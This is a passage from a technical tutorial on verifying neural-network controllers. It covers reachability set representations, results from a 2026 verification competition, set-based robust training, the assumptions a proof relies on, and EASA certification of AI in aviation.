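at each step $k$, where $\sigma_k$ is a new symbol between −1 and 1. The model then limits both the total bias and its change from one step to the next, so an engineer no longer needs two separate analyses.

If splitting would produce too many cases, the program can keep one convex set and use the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. For an input between −1 and 1, this gives the exact output range $[0,1]$, whereas the affine parallelogram gave $[-0.5,1]$, but it does not improve the upper bound on $\max(x,y)$.

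The constraints make bounds slower to compute. A bound on a zonotope is a sum of magnitudes, but a bound on a star set or constrained zonotope requires solving a linear program. Finding tight lower and upper bounds for 100 unstable neurons may require solving 200 linear programs.

### Hybrid zonotopes and recurrent networks

A hybrid zonotope stores many cases in one description by adding symbols that can only be −1 or 1. For a ReLU with $z$ between −1 and 1, write the input as $z=p-q$, with $p$ and $q$ between 0 and 1, and add a binary symbol $b$:

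$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=p, \qquad p\le\frac{1+b}{2}, \qquad q\le\frac{1-b}{2}.$$

If $b=1$, then $q$ must be zero and the output equals the input. If $b=-1$, then $p$ and the output must both be zero. The description is exact, and letting $b$ take any value between −1 and 1 turns it into the triangle.

The description of the set grows only in proportion to the number of unstable neurons. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, count one binary symbol, four continuous symbols and three equations for each one. Checking whether the set contains an unsafe state is harder because it requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, and the solver may have to search through exponentially many combinations of values for the binary symbols.

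Zhang and Xu apply the method to recurrent networks, where each neuron's output also depends on its layer's outputs at the previous time step. Two time steps can therefore depend on each other through the network's memory as well as through the plant. Zhang and Xu match the shared constraints of consecutive steps so that both steps refer to the same starting state. This avoids converting the recurrent network into one very large feed-forward network.

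Their main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network with four memory units models the carts, and another with eight controls them. Five successive states, 0.1 seconds apart, gave these numbers:

| State | Unstable ReLUs | Binary combinations, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 |
| 5 | 9 | 512 |

With nine binary symbols, the reachable sets were exact. With a limit of two binary symbols, the program described the two ReLUs with the largest triangles exactly and approximated the others with their triangles. These sets were larger but still contained the exact ones. An engineer can adjust the limit to trade precision for speed.

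Zhang and Xu also worked backwards from an unsafe region to find every starting state that would reach it at the fifth state. This gives actual unsafe runs of the model, which an over-approximation of the forward reachable sets cannot provide.

The example covers only 0.4 seconds, and Zhang and Xu report no running times. If the number of unstable ReLUs kept rising by two per step, it would be about 100 after fifty steps. The sets are also exact only for the trained model of the carts, so a proof about the carts themselves would need a bound on the model's error.

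Binary choices can also describe a curved plant by enclosing it between piecewise-linear bounds. For $x^2$ on $[0,1]$, a single piece leaves a gap of 0.25 between the bounds, and ten equal pieces leave a gap of 0.0025. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) uses such enclosures for nonlinear plants and combines forward with backward analysis. They note that these combinatorial methods are more precise than passing sets through the loop, but take much more computation.

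### Linear bounds with branch-and-bound

Branch-and-bound starts with linear bounds, which take little compute. If a bound does not prove the property, the program splits the problem in two, bounds each part, and discards any part for which the bound proves the property. The proof is complete when no parts remain.

The program can split either the inputs or the neurons. Splitting a neuron creates one case in which its weighted sum is at least zero and another in which it is at most zero. For

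$$\max(x,y)=y+\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y),$$

the first case gives $x$ and the second gives $y$. With inputs between 0 and 1, both have an upper bound of 1, so a single split gives the exact answer. Splitting the inputs instead leaves a small square at the corner where both inputs are 1. If its sides have length $s$, the bound there is $1+s/2$, so no finite number of squares gives the exact answer.

The verifier must also use the condition that defines each case. Suppose it needs an upper bound on $x-1.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. In the case $x\ge0$, the expression is $-0.5x$. If the verifier forgets the condition, it gets an upper bound of 0.5, at $x=-1$. To avoid this, it adds the condition with a multiplier $\beta\ge0$:

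$$-0.5x \;\le\; -0.5x+\beta x \qquad\text{when } x\ge0.$$

With $\beta=0.5$, the right-hand side is zero for every $x$, so the upper bound is exact. These multipliers are the "beta" in alpha-beta-CROWN, and the "alpha" is the adjustable slope of the lower line for ReLU. The verifier can improve both by gradient descent instead of solving a linear program for every case.

Neuron splitting is most useful when a network has many inputs but few unstable neurons. Control problems usually have few state variables, so the tutorial by Li and colleagues concentrates on input splitting. For each piece of the input region, the verifier multiplies each input's width by the absolute value of its coefficient in the linear bound and splits the input with the largest product. This heuristic does not always choose the best split.

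The tutorial treats the plant, controller and safety condition as a single graph of elementary operations. A product of two uncertain quantities, for example, has the lower bound

$$xy \;\ge\; l_y x+l_x y-l_x l_y,$$

where $l_x$ and $l_y$ are the lower bounds of $x$ and $y$. This holds because $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)$ is never negative. Similar bounds cover division, powers and trigonometric functions, so the backward calculation can preserve dependence through both the network and the plant.

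For reachability over several steps, Li and colleagues compute a box around the next state and use it as the input for the following step, which loses the dependence between state variables. A program could instead join several steps into one graph, but each step would add another copy of the network, with more neurons to bound and possibly split.

### Joining linear bounds to a Taylor model of the plant

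Alpha-beta-CROWN can return the linear bounds themselves as well as their numerical range, so another program can use them in a model of the plant. Suppose the plant is $\dot x=x^2+u$, the state starts at $x=0.5\varepsilon_1$, and the verifier proves

$$-2x-0.1 \;\le\; \pi(x) \;\le\; -1.8x+0.1$$

for every such state. The line halfway between the bounds is $-1.9x$, and neither bound is more than 0.15 away from it. The command is therefore

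$$u=-1.9x+0.15\eta=-0.95\varepsilon_1+0.15\eta.$$

The actuator holds this command for 0.1 seconds, so the program uses the same $\eta$ throughout the control step. Expanding the motion in time gives

$$x(0.1)=x+0.1(x^2+u)+0.005\,\ddot x(\xi)$$

for some instant $\xi$ during the step. With a trial range of ±0.7 for the state, the speed $|\dot x|$ is at most $0.49+1.1=1.59$. The state then stays within ±0.659, so the trial range is valid. Since $\ddot x=2x\dot x$, the last term is less than 0.012 in magnitude, and the next state is

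$$0.405\varepsilon_1+0.025\varepsilon_1^2+0.015\eta+[-0.012,\,0.012].$$

The next state's range is about $[-0.41,0.46]$, narrower than the starting range of ±0.5. If the program had passed only the command's range, ±1.1, to the plant, the next state's range would have been about $[-0.60,0.65]$. The linear bounds preserve the controller's stabilising effect, and the Taylor model preserves the plant's curvature.

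At the next control step, the program must bound the network again over the new set of states. As with a zonotope, it can use the noise symbols as the verifier's inputs and the Taylor polynomial as the first part of the graph. However, the bounds on the network are still only linear, so the gap between them is large for a strongly curved controller unless the program splits the set.

### The families compared

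The table describes each family in its basic form, though many tools combine several of them.

| Family | Dependence kept | ReLU | Smooth functions | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affine forms | Linear | Exact only when stable | Linear enclosure | Grows with the number of symbols | Large remainders for wide sets |
| Polynomial zonotopes | Powers and products of symbols | Smaller remainder, never exact at the kink | Polynomials exact up to the degree limit | Number of terms rises steeply with symbols and degree | Exact ranges are hard to compute |
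| Taylor models | Powers and products of the initial uncertainties | Needs a polynomial enclosure | Very accurate for narrow sets | Similar to polynomial zonotopes | Error intervals do not cancel |
| Chebyshev expansions | Same as the polynomial method that uses them | No gain | Accurate on wide sets, including sharp gates | Higher degree for wider sets | Little gain for typical starting sets |
| Decision diagrams | Linear in each case | Exact | Linear enclosure | Up to $2^n$ cases for $n$ unstable neurons | Cases multiply over time |
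| Star sets and constrained zonotopes | Linear, with constraints between symbols | Exact with splitting, otherwise a triangle | Linear enclosure | Linear programs for tight bounds | Too many sets, or convexity losses |
| Hybrid zonotopes | Linear in each case, in one description | Exact | Piecewise-linear enclosure | Mixed-integer programs | Solving time can grow exponentially |
| Linear bounds with branch-and-bound | Linear from the inputs to one chosen quantity | Exact after enough neuron splits | Tighter as input pieces shrink | Number of pieces, many processed in parallel | No single set to reuse at the next step |

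## What has been verified by 2026, and what such a proof assumes

The yearly competition that supplied the car example best shows what these methods can prove in practice. Sasaki and colleagues report that in the 2026 edition, four tools attempted twelve benchmark problems on the same server, with a 64-core processor and 995 GB of memory. The organisers publish the code and deliberately do not rank the tools.

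CORA represents sets as polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant, while CROWN-Reach combines Taylor models with CROWN's linear bounds. The fourth tool, immrax, also takes its network bounds from CROWN but assumes the network reacts continuously.

### Results of the 2026 competition

In the table, ✓ means that the tool proved the requirement, ✗ that it found a violation, and ? that the result was "unknown". The numbers are computing times in seconds, and a dash means that the tool reported no result.

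| Problem | State variables | Hidden neurons | Duration | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 0.5 | ✓ 0.1 |
| TORA, ReLU | 4 | 3 × 100 | 20 s | ✓ 9.0 | ✓ 2.9 | ✓ 66 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s | ✓ 4.7 | ✓ 7.1 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.04 |
| TORA, tanh output | 4 | 3 × 20 | 5 s | ✓ 2.4 | ✓ 5.9 | ✓ 0.1 | ✓ 0.04 |
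| Unicycle car | 4 | 500 | 10 s | ✓ 8.0 | ✓ 10.5 | ✓ 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | not given | 1 s | ✓ 4.1 | ✓ 0.6 | ✓ 4.1 | ✗ 0.03 |
| Double pendulum, "less robust" | 4 | 2 × 25 | 1 s | ? 5.6 | ✓ 67 | ✓ 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | 4 | 2 × 25 | 0.4 s | ✗ 5.6 | ✗ 1.2 | ✗ 0.4 | – |
| Aeroplane | 12 | not given | 2 s | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | ✗ 1.9 | – |
| Collision avoidance (8 versions) | 3 | 5 × 20, nine networks | 10 s | 3 ✓, 5 ✗ | 3 ✓, 5 ✗ | 2 ✓, 2 ✗ | – |
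| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | ✓ 7.2 | unclear, 0.9 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | ✓ 33 | ✓ 3,466 | ? 9.5 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | ? 95 | – | ? 7.5 | – |
| Navigation, ordinary controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | ✓ 412 | ✓ 135 | ? | – |
| Navigation, robust controller | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22 | ✓ 7.6 | ✓ 33 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | not given | 10 s | ✓ 227, smaller start | ? 6.5 | – | – |

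At least one tool reached a verdict on 21 of the 23 problems, counting each version separately. The exceptions were the docking spacecraft and the cart-pole with its full starting ranges. immrax's result on attitude control is unclear because its results table lists a violation, while the accompanying text describes a proof.

The quadrotor, a drone with twelve state variables, is the largest system with a proof. It has to bring its altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and hold it there, and six of the variables can start anywhere within ±0.4. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach divided the starting set into 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide, so its proof covers a trillionth of the original volume.

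The cart-pole is a pole balanced on a moving cart. Its controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, so approximation errors can build up over 500 control steps in a ten-second run. CORA completed the proof only after each of the four starting ranges was cut to 40% of its width, which leaves 2.6% of the original volume of starting states.

In the docking problem, a spacecraft must slow down as it approaches another. With positions $s_x$, $s_y$ in metres and velocities $v_x$, $v_y$ in metres per second, the requirement is

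$$\sqrt{v_x^2+v_y^2}\;\le\;0.2+0.002054\,\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}.$$

CORA's reachable set explodes during the 40 seconds, although simulated runs look stable. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit. The limit can't be the whole explanation, because the reachable set does not depend on it. The starting set also leaves little room for error. At its worst corner the spacecraft moves at 0.396 metres per second and the limit is 0.403, so a speed bound that is 2% too high exceeds the limit. JuliaReach found a proof after halving the starting velocities. The spacecraft then starts at no more than 0.198 metres per second, which is below the limit at any distance.

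The evidence for a reported violation can also be stronger or weaker. CORA encloses each violating run in a reachable set because an ordinary simulation might be inaccurate. CROWN-Reach relied only on random simulation for the violations in the collision-avoidance problem.

The previous edition used the same problems and hardware. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2025) also report results for a fifth tool, NNV, which did not return in 2026. The other four tools reached the same verdicts in both years, so 2026 added no new proofs on these benchmarks. The main change is that JuliaReach is faster. After its developers rewrote their Taylor-model libraries, its proof for the "less robust" double pendulum took 14 minutes instead of 40. CORA's time for the quadrotor barely changed, from 30 seconds in 2025 to 33 in 2026.

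The networks are still small. None has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or twelve inputs.

### Training a controller that is easier to verify

The navigation problem has a robot that must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, with two controllers to verify, an ordinary one and one trained to be robust. CORA took 412 seconds and many splits to verify the ordinary controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the robust one.

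The robust controller comes from set-based training. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) developed the method for classifiers, and *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extended it to controllers. In reinforcement learning, a controller improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. Wendl and colleagues build on an algorithm that trains two networks: an actor, which issues the commands, and a critic, which estimates how much reward a command will eventually bring. Ordinary training adjusts the actor's weights to raise the critic's estimate.

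Set-based training adds a second aim. At each training step, the program surrounds the state with a box of possible sensor errors, up to $\epsilon$ in each variable. It carries this box through the actor as a zonotope, using the affine rules for ReLU and tanh, and obtains a zonotope of possible commands. For a single command with coefficients $g_1,\dots,g_q$, it then adds the penalty

$$\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\big(2(|g_1|+\dots+|g_q|)\big),$$

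where $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty and the expression inside the logarithm is the width of the command's range.

The small network from the earlier section had the output $-4+0.05\varepsilon_1-0.2\varepsilon_2$. The magnitudes of its coefficients sum to 0.25, so the logarithm's derivative is $1/0.25=4$ with respect to the first coefficient and $-4$ with respect to the second. A small gradient-descent step reduces both magnitudes by the same amount, for example to 0.03 and 0.18. In practice the program passes these derivatives back through the layers and changes the weights.

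The zonotope contains the remainder terms as well as the sensor errors, so the penalty makes the controller less sensitive and also reduces the looseness that the linear approximation adds during verification. Training against individual attacks, where a program searches for especially harmful errors, does not reduce the remainders. In Wendl and colleagues' tests, controllers trained that way resisted the attacks they had trained on, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of ordinary controllers. Set-based training allowed proofs for sensor errors up to nine times as large. The improvement was not specific to zonotopes, since CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and NNV all verified the robust navigation controller, while only CORA and CROWN-Reach verified the ordinary one.

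Too strong a penalty produces a controller that does too little, because a controller that ignored its sensors would have a command range of zero width. Take the unstable plant $x'=1.2x+u$ with $u=-k(x+\nu)$, where $\nu$ is a sensor error of up to $\epsilon$. With $k=0.7$, the largest deviation settles at $0.7\epsilon/0.5=1.4\epsilon$. Halving $k$ halves the width of the command range but raises this deviation to $0.35\epsilon/0.15\approx2.3\epsilon$, and below $k=0.2$ the loop is unstable. The reward has to counteract the tendency to do too little. In one of the tests, the most robust controller for a vertically moving drone reached its goal more slowly than the others.

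With the simpler version of the method, ten passes of training for the navigation task took 4.4 seconds instead of 2.4. A version that also carries sets through the critic took 12.4 seconds. Wendl and colleagues still recommend verifying the finished controller, because the training does not provide any guarantees.

### How much sensor and actuator error the benchmarks contain

The competition's problems contain almost no sensor or actuator error. In the general problem statement, the network receives the sampled state without measurement error. Most of the uncertainty is in the initial state, and after that the model is deterministic in nearly every problem.

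One exception is the unicycle car, whose acceleration has an error of at most 0.0001 metres per second squared. If the error stayed at its maximum for the full ten seconds and the controller did not correct it, the speed would change by 0.001 metres per second and the distance travelled by 5 millimetres, whereas the starting positions vary by 5 centimetres. A proof for this car therefore gives little indication of how well the method would work with a realistic actuator.

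The collision-avoidance problem involves much more uncertainty, because a pilot carries out the network's advisories. The pilot may respond to most new advisories with any of three accelerations, and the requirement has to hold for every choice. Over ten seconds, that allows up to $3^{10}=59{,}049$ sequences. The tools analysed only one or two of them, assuming that the pilot always picks the middle acceleration or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For an aircraft that starts by descending at 22.5 feet per second, the requirement is proved under the first assumption but violated under the second. Even the second assumption may miss the worst sequence, since a pilot who comes closer at one step may receive a stronger advisory at the next.

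Recent work by Akinwande and colleagues has a similar gap. They add a bounded disturbance to the next state, which can represent an actuator error, but their controller reads the exact state. Wendl and colleagues include sensor errors at every control step. For the drone that moves only vertically, they proved stability with errors of up to 0.15 in each measured variable, although they had assumed errors of only 0.1 during training.

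Noise symbols for sensor errors would be straightforward to add to the competition's problems. The tools' results with exact readings do not show how many of the proofs would still hold with those errors.

### From a computed bound to a safe machine

A reachability calculation proves a statement about a mathematical model. An engineer who concludes from it that a real machine is safe relies on five premises:

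1. The plant model covers everything the real plant can do.
2. Every sensor and actuator error stays within its bound.
3. Wherever two quantities share a noise symbol, they really depend on the same cause.
4. The enclosures are mathematically correct, and so is the code that computes them, including its rounding.
5. The requirement and the duration in the calculation express what safety demands.

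If all five assumptions hold, every run from the starting set is safe for that duration. If any of them fails, the machine may still be safe, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

### Plant models that leave something out

No differential equation describes a real vehicle exactly, and the benchmark models are simpler than most. The two cars drive on a flat road, the single pendulum has no friction and a gravitational acceleration of 1, and the aeroplane's controller sets the total forces on the aircraft directly, with no model of aerodynamics. Wendl and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the assumed model and that a mismatch with the real system can invalidate them.

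An engineer can often deal with such a mismatch by adding it to the model as a disturbance. A road that rises or falls by up to 2%, for example, changes a car's acceleration by up to 0.2 metres per second squared. The equation for the follower's speed then becomes

$$\dot v = a + 0.2\,\varepsilon,$$

with a similar term for the lead car. If the slope stays the same for five seconds and the controller does not react, each car's position changes by up to 2.5 metres and its speed by up to 1 metre per second. The safe distance grows by 1.4 metres for every metre per second of the follower's speed. With separate noise symbols for the two slopes, the safety margin can therefore shrink by $2.5+2.5+1.4=6.4$ metres. The proof has to succeed with that much less room, apart from whatever the controller recovers by reacting.

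This works only for effects that someone has thought of or measured. Recorded runs can reveal others. If the model does not cover a recorded run, it needs larger error terms, and conformance testing determines how large. But a burst tyre or a frozen control surface changes the equations. A disturbance wide enough to include such a fault would usually make the proof fail, so the engineer needs a separate model and proof for each fault, or some other protection against it.

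### Errors that exceed their bounds

A damaged sensor's error can exceed a bound taken from a data sheet or past recordings, and error can exceed a statistical cut-off even without damage. The usual protection is run-time monitoring, in which software switches to a simpler backup system if it detects evidence that an error has exceeded its bound.

A monitor cannot measure the true distance exactly, so it has to compare measurements with each other or with a prediction. Suppose a car has two distance sensors, each accurate to ±3 centimetres. If both are within their bounds, their readings differ by at most 6 centimetres, so a larger difference proves that at least one sensor has exceeded its bound.

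Even with a smaller difference, one sensor may be faulty. If the other is within its bound, the faulty one can be wrong by as much as 9 centimetres without raising an alarm. If the controller uses the mean of the two readings, the largest undetected error of that mean is $(9+3)/2=6$ centimetres, so a proof that allows for an error of ±6 centimetres in the mean covers every undetected failure of a single sensor.

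Checking that two sensors agree does not detect an error that affects both alike. If fog shifts both readings by half a metre, they still agree. Sensors that work on different physical principles are less likely to fail together, but the engineer has to justify that independence. The backup system also needs its own proof, which must start from every state in which an alarm can occur.

### Causes that are not really shared

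Sharing a noise symbol can tighten a bound. If the two cars in the previous example are always on the same slope, one symbol is enough for both. The changes in their positions then cancel, and the safety margin shrinks by 1.4 metres instead of 6.4. But the lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead, so near the top of a hill it may already be going down while the follower is still climbing. The smaller bound would then be wrong.

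The unicycle benchmark specifies only a range for its acceleration error, not whether the error can change during a run. JuliaReach models the error as an unknown constant, which is equivalent to using one noise symbol for the whole run, so its analysis leaves out errors that change. The difference hardly matters for an error this small, but for the earlier machine that overcorrects, a bias that changed at every step could double the largest position error.

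An engineer can check whether a proof depends on this premise by repeating the calculation with separate symbols, which are always sound. If the second calculation also succeeds, the proof does not depend on the premise. If only the first succeeds, the engineer needs evidence from tests of whole runs that the cause is constant, or the same for both quantities.

### Errors in the verifier and its arithmetic

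Verifiers are complicated programs and have sometimes given wrong results. CORA, for example, gave 18 incorrect answers in the 2025 competition for neural-network verifiers.

Agreement between tools gives some protection against bugs, since CORA and CROWN-Reach represent sets differently and would have to make the same mistake. But the tools are not completely independent. CROWN-Reach and immrax both use CROWN, and JuliaReach uses DeepZ's zonotope rule for ReLU. The competition also runs every tool in a standard software package so that others can repeat the results. A repeated run confirms that the program produced the reported answer, but any bug in the program will affect that run too.

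A more reliable approach is to let a second, much simpler program check the result. For a ReLU with input between −1 and 3, for example, a verifier might report the enclosure

$$0.75z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; 0.75z+0.75.$$

The difference between ReLU and a straight line can be largest or smallest only at the two ends of the interval or at the kink. The checker therefore needs to test only three points:

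| $z$ | Lower line | ReLU | Upper line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 3 | 3 |

ReLU lies between the lines at all three points, so the enclosure is correct regardless of how the verifier found it. If rounding had reduced the last constant from 0.75 to 0.749999, the check would fail at −1 and at 3. The checker can avoid rounding errors by using exact fractions, and its code can be short enough to prove correct in a system such as Lean. Checking a whole control loop takes more work, because the checker must also confirm every matrix multiplication, every enclosure of the plant's motion and every order reduction.

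Rounding occurs in two places, one of which is the verifier. PyRAT's pessimistic rounding is optional, as Lemesle and colleagues explain, but a strict proof needs it.

The second place is the machine itself, where the network's own rounding depends on the order of operations. In 32-bit arithmetic,

$$(16{,}777{,}216+1)-16{,}777{,}216=0,$$

because the sum in brackets needs one more binary digit than the format can store. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. A proof about exact real numbers covers neither calculation by itself.

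Treating the rounding as another bounded error solves this. Adding up $n$ products and a bias in 32-bit arithmetic gives an error of at most about

$$(n+1)\times 2^{-24}\times S,$$

where $S$ is the sum of the magnitudes of all the terms. This standard bound holds for every order of addition, provided that no number is too large or too small for the format. If a neuron has 64 inputs, and all inputs, weights and the bias lie between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.00025. Giving each neuron a noise symbol with that coefficient extends the proof to the network as the car's computer runs it. Tanh and the sigmoid need an additional term for the accuracy of the software library that computes them.

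Engineers often compress a network by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers to save memory. For weights between −1 and 1, this changes each one by up to 0.004, and the 64 changes together can shift the neuron's sum by 0.25, a thousand times the rounding bound. It is therefore better to verify the compressed network directly.

### Requirements that fall short of safety

The proof for the two cars covers five seconds. By then the lead car has slowed from 32 to about 23 metres per second and is still braking. The proof does not cover the eleven or so additional seconds the car would need to stop.

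A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally. In the collision-avoidance problem, the calculation begins 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and checks their vertical distance for ten seconds, leaving the last 15 seconds unchecked. A proof therefore does not show that the aircraft will be at different heights when they lose horizontal separation. The five reported violations are also not near mid-air collisions, because the aircraft are still far apart horizontally.

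The starting set matters as much as the duration. In the cruise-control problem, the follower's speed starts between 30 and 30.2 metres per second, and both cars start with an acceleration of exactly zero. Covering all speeds from 20 to 40 metres per second for both cars, in steps of 0.2, would take 10,000 separate calculations, or less than an hour and a half at JuliaReach's half a second each. Including other starting distances and accelerations would multiply the number of calculations, and the controller might really be unsafe in some of these situations.

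Some of these gaps have technical solutions. An invariant set extends a proof to unlimited time, and a supervisor can restrict the network to states that a proof covers. But someone still has to decide which situations the machine will encounter and what counts as harm. No verifier can check that decision, because the requirement is part of its input.

### Mathematical proof and regulatory certification

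Researchers often call a verifier's output a certificate, but in aviation, certification is an authority's decision that a product meets its safety requirements. A reachability proof can provide only part of the evidence for that decision.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) summarised its approach in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026. It asks for evidence that a system performs its intended function safely within a declared operational domain. That includes robustness, but also the selection and quality of the training data, performance monitoring, the role of the human operator and a link to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. According to the paper, a machine-learning model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. The proofs described here analyse the finished network and make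 no use of the training data.

EASA's questions still overlap with the five premises. Applicants have to state the boundaries of the operational domain, which corresponds to the starting set and the error bounds. They also have to explain how they will detect unexpected behaviour after deployment. EASA also asks whether the expected role of the human is realistic in both normal and abnormal operation. For the collision-avoidance system, this question concerns the pilot's accelerations, which the competition's tools fixed in advance.

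EASA proposes that an organisation may not need to qualify an AI-based tool if it fully and independently verifies the tool's output. Under the same proposal, if the organisation relies on the output without such a check, it needs to qualify the tool in proportion to the risk. A reachability program is not an AI-based tool, but the same reasoning would favour verifiers whose results a small independent program can check.

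EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace ran a joint project on formal methods. According to EASA, the project concluded that these methods can help assess the stability and robustness of machine-learning models, and their compliance with intended behaviour, for a set of key certification objectives. The project's report does not recommend particular methods or tools. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA sets objectives for developers, but that there are no regulatory guidelines yet on which tools and methods to use to meet them.

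The rules are unfinished. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act, and invited comments on them. The trade-press article *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) describes their scope as AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2). It also mentions a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would apply the framework to the separate areas of aviation.

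A neural network that flies a drone without real-time human intervention would probably fall under EASA's Level 3 (advanced automation). EASA first explored that level in June 2026, in draft technical guidance that was open for comment for ten weeks. The draft also added reinforcement learning, the method used to train the robust navigation controller.

SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, are also developing an industry standard, through a joint committee on AI set up in 2019. The committee's first report, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021), set out what a new standard would need to allow machine learning in safety-critical systems. The draft standard, ED-324 or ARP6983, was open for comment until mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The committee's presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International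 and EUROCAE, 2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The work programme on EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists June 2027 as the target for a separate analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

Until guidance on methods exists, a developer who wants to rely on a reachability proof has to agree with the authority on what the proof will count as evidence for. EASA's conference paper recommends early, non-binding technical discussions for new uses of AI, partly to avoid surprises late in certification.
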